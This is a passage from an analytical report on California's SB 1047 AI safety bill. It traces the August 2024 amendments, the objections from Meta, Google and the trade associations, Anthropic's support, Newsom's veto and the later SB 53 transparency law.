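Wiener announced the last large set of amendments on 15 August 2024, the day the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill. The amended text appeared on 19 August and changed again on 22 August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). The legislature gave the bill final approval a week later.

By then Google had given other reasons for its opposition besides the "least favorable jurisdictions" remark. Context's *Battle rages over US's first binding AI safety bill in California* quotes a July letter from Google, possibly the same one. In it, Google complained of "uncertain definitions and harsh penalties" and "unreasonable foreseeability and liability provisions", which it thought likely to drive AI innovation out of California.

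The table compares the five main amendments with the objections that the press quoted from each company.

| August amendment | Meta or Google objection it met | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care instead of reasonable assurance | Partly: Meta's "unrealistic obligations", Google's "uncertain definitions" | The ban on risky releases; no agreed safety test |
| No penalty of perjury | None quoted | A senior officer still had to sign a yearly statement |
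| No Frontier Model Division | None quoted | Another state agency took over its main powers |
| Fines only after harm or imminent danger | Partly: Google's "harsh penalties" | Injunctions before any harm |
| $10 million minimum for fine-tuners | Partly: Meta's warning about startups | The original developer's responsibility for modified copies |

The amendments did not address Sherman's complaint about fragmented regulation, since SB 1047 was still a state bill. The amended bill also still required companies that rent out large computing clusters, as Google does, to check who their biggest customers were, with fines of up to $50,000 for a first failure.

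### Reasonable care and safety tests

Calvin explained reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The change replaced a standard about an outcome with one about the developer's conduct. Because reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence cases, company lawyers would have had many court decisions to consult, although few or none about AI models.

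The final text applies a standard of reasonable care to the protocol, the tests and the safeguards. The California Legislature kept the ban on risky releases as a flat prohibition that does not mention reasonable care. Under a literal reading, a careful developer that misjudged its model could still have broken the law. A court might have read the two provisions together and excused the developer, but Meta's lawyers would have had to advise the company before any court had ruled.

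Trade associations thought the new standard changed little. In its *Request for Veto* (2024), sent on 6 September for 14 organizations, the California Chamber of Commerce asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not "totally eliminate" the chance of a third party causing catastrophe. Release could still be reasonable under the bill, which prohibited only unreasonable risks. The Chamber also compared developers to engine makers held "automatically liable" for any dangerous product that someone builds around their engine, but the bill contained no such automatic liability.

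In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, the Harvard law professor Lessig (2024) had already answered a similar claim by members of Congress. He wrote that the bill created no liability simply because someone misused a model downstream. But he overstated his case when he added that it did nothing to "restrict access" to models, because the release ban would have restricted access to a model too dangerous to publish.

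A less noticed amendment bears on Sherman's complaint that there were no benchmarks. It let developers choose their exact tests after training began, provided they recorded them before release. They still had to describe a testing procedure before training. A company could therefore have used tests that did not exist when it started training, but it would still have had to judge for itself when its testing was good enough.

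Some of the final wording was stricter. The bill had always excluded harm from public information, but the exclusion now covered only information reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person". Calvin gave the example of an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers that helped someone make a biological weapon, which the bill would now count as a critical harm. Outside audits would also have begun in 2026, two years earlier than in the June text.

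### Fines, injunctions and oversight

The June text had left it unclear whether the state could fine a developer before anyone was hurt. The final text allowed fines only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum fines remained 10 and 30 percent, but the percentages now applied to the cost of the computing used for training.

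The attorney general could still seek an injunction, and the text did not require harm. Calvin argued that existing law already limited this power, because California courts grant injunctions only against wrongs that threaten irreparable injury. The amendments also removed deletion and full shutdown from the list of remedies, although a court could still order any other relief it thought appropriate. For a company like Meta, an injunction would have mattered most before release, because a court cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

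The final text dropped the perjury clause, which had worried mainly the trade associations, and instead required a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division but gave its job of updating the computing thresholds to the existing Government Operations Agency. The agency would also have issued binding rules for auditors, whereas the division could only have given guidance. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community, would have had to approve new thresholds. Like the division, the agency could not have changed the $100 million condition.

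### The $10 million minimum

Timothy B. Lee estimated that, at computing prices at the time, the bill already exempted anyone who spent less than about $30 million on fine-tuning, so the new $10 million minimum would have exempted almost nobody else at first. It would have exempted more developers once prices fell by two-thirds or the state lowered the computing threshold. Calvin stressed that no agency could change the minimum, which gave startups a lasting guarantee.

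Meta gained less from the exemption for people who fine-tune models, because it did not reduce the original developer's duties. The new requirement that a model cause or "materially enable" a harm probably helped Meta more. Russell Wald of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI still opposed the bill, telling the Los Angeles Times that the amendments seemed "more about optics than substance" and did little for open-source communities.

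### What Meta and Google said about the amended bill

Meta declined to discuss the amendments with the Los Angeles Times for its 16 August article. A week earlier, McKinley had called the bill hard to "red line and fix". Meta's refusal to comment does not show whether the company still held that view.

Meta took a position again on 29 August, after the final vote, in an unsigned statement quoted by CalMatters (2024). It said the bill would stifle AI development in California, hurt business growth and jobs, and break with the state's tradition of open-source innovation. It called the bill "well intended but not ready to become law". When Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, Meta's public affairs manager, Jamie Radice, repeated the claims about AI development, business and open source almost word for word. She added that Meta supported "responsible AI regulations", according to Digitpatrox's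 *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill*, a copy of The Verge's report.

The amendments had clearly not won Meta's support. Neither statement mentions a particular amendment, so it is impossible to tell whether Meta regarded the reasonable care standard as an improvement. McKinley had implied that the bill was nearly beyond repair. "Not ready" might suggest that more work could have saved it, but two words in a press statement are weak evidence for that.

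Google's position is harder to follow because news summaries like the following do not show which company made which argument. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* names Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents at the time of the Assembly's vote on 28 August. According to the article, the bill's opponents in the industry argued that the federal government should set safety rules and that the bill targeted developers instead of the people who misuse AI. In September, KQED reported that companies like Google and Meta feared a "chilling effect on code sharing".

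On the day of the veto, Google spokesperson Jenn Crider told The Verge that the company joined "many small and larger developers" in thanking Newsom. The Verge also reported that some companies had muted their criticism after the amendments, but did not name them. Google may have been one of them, but its thanks for the veto suggests it had not come to accept the bill.

Some opponents objected to the bill's basic approach, so changing the legal standard or the size of the fines would not have satisfied them. In an August letter published by NetChoice (2024), signatories from across the political spectrum asked for a veto. They acknowledged that the bill's supporters had amended it in good faith, but still objected that it regulated "model development instead of misuse". Neither Meta nor Google went that far in the passages that the press quoted from their letters.

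### Anthropic and the companies' employees

Anthropic had asked for changes in July and got many of them. In its letter that month, it listed broad pre-harm enforcement among the provisions it considered outside the bill's "safety core". On 21 August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and what the company had proposed. Anthropic (2024) concluded in this second letter that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

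Amodei thought the bill would require companies to be honest about their safety protocols and give them a reason to make those protocols effective. He thought a company like his could manage the burden of complying. His remaining concerns were that the attorney general could still seek injunctions before any harm occurred, that the audit rules were ambiguous, and that cloud providers still had to investigate customers. He also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, saying they had been slow to see how much unnecessary burden it might impose.

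His letter is good evidence against the claim that no frontier developer could accept the amended bill. It is weaker evidence against Meta's main objection, because Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models. If the state had blocked a risky release, Anthropic could have added safeguards on its own servers and tried again, while an open-weight developer has no comparable way to control a model after release. The two companies could therefore have read the bill the same way and still disagreed about whether to support it.

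Amodei's letter is directly relevant to Google, which also keeps its main models closed. He also dismissed the idea that companies would leave California over SB 1047 as "just theatre", according to Context. Google had warned in July that the bill would drive innovation out of the state.

Some of the companies' own employees also supported the bill. On 9 September, about 120 current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a joint statement, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gives 113 signatories and cites a San Francisco Standard count of 19 current employees of Google DeepMind and three of Meta.

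These people spoke only for themselves and were a tiny share of either company's staff. Their statement shows that some people inside the laboratories thought safety testing was practical, but it does not identify the agreed benchmark that Sherman said was missing.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He mainly objected that it selected models by cost and computing power, when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He said a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". The Chamber of Commerce had made a similar point three weeks earlier, but it does not appear in the published extracts from Meta's and Google's letters. The argument does not obviously help Meta, because a law based on danger instead of size could have covered open-weight models that SB 1047 left alone, including Llama 3.1.

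Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model, and applied the same strict standards to a large model's most basic functions as to critical decisions or sensitive data. This is closer to the opponents' argument that the law should regulate uses of AI, not its development. His demand for rules based on evidence and his reference to federal guidance still being prepared resemble Sherman's complaint about missing standards. Like both companies, he worried about curtailing innovation.

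But Newsom did not mention open-weight models, fine-tuning or a developer's responsibility for other people's misuse, which were central to Meta's case. He also rejected the view that California should leave AI regulation to the federal government.

The overlap does not show that the companies persuaded Newsom. He had told a conference in mid-September that California dominated AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, which a governor might want without any lobbying. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that the veto added to criticism that he sided too often with companies such as Meta and Google. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the veto on the technology industry's power. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published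 by his office, Wiener complained instead that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had not raised these points while there was still time to amend it.

### SB 53

Newsom set up a working group on AI when he vetoed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, and Wiener used its work to refine a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed that bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

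The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) sets rules on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers, and provides for a public computing cluster. Unlike SB 1047, it does not ban risky releases or require developers to be able to shut a model down. Lawmakers wrote in the act's findings that safety would still depend partly on developers "taking due care", whereas SB 1047 would have made reasonable care a legal duty.

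Meta responded much more warmly to SB 53 than it had to SB 1047. Before Newsom signed the bill, Meta spokesperson Jim Cullinan said the company supported regulation that balanced guardrails with innovation. He called SB 53 "a step in that direction" with room for improvement, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. After the signing, Meta called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

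The trade associations that opposed SB 53 included the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress. Gizmodo identified the last two as having Google and Meta among their members. Google's own position is unclear. KQED and TechCrunch reported Meta's view but did not quote Google.

Meta could support SB 53 without having changed its mind about SB 1047, because the new law left out most of what Sherman had attacked. Under SB 53, a company can publish a protocol without proving to a court that its tests were adequate, and it can release weights without the state deciding whether the risk was unreasonable. Meta had also published its own safety framework in February 2025, so a duty to disclose one would have been a relatively small burden.

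The objection to fragmented regulation is the exception, because SB 53 is a state law too. Either Meta had become less worried about separate state rules, or it had never thought them reason enough to oppose a bill it could otherwise accept.

### Meta and Google since SB 53

In August 2025, shortly before it praised SB 53, Meta set up a political committee in California to support state candidates who favored light regulation of AI, and planned to spend tens of millions of dollars. This suggests that Meta still wanted to prevent stricter laws, even though it could accept a transparency law. A Los Angeles Times article from late 2025, carried by Magzter, described technology companies funding new organizations and strengthening their ties with the Trump administration.

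Meta has become more cautious about open weights. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" as AI approached superintelligence, meaning abilities well beyond those of people. A year earlier he had presented open release as the way to spread AI safely. SB 1047 cannot explain the change, because Newsom had vetoed it ten months before. Meta had warned California not to damage the open-weight field, but by December 2026 it no longer led that field. According to Sebastian Raschka, the best American open-weight model then came from Amazon, though Meta may still have been publishing weights.

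In September 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in AI development, as Axios reported that December in *AI leaders beg*. A slowdown could restrict Google's research far more than SB 1047 would have, since the bill set no limit on the pace of progress. But Hassabis was supporting a proposal for the leading developers as a group, while Google had opposed one state's rules on liability and penalties. The two positions are compatible, so his support for a slowdown does not show that Google would now accept a law like SB 1047.
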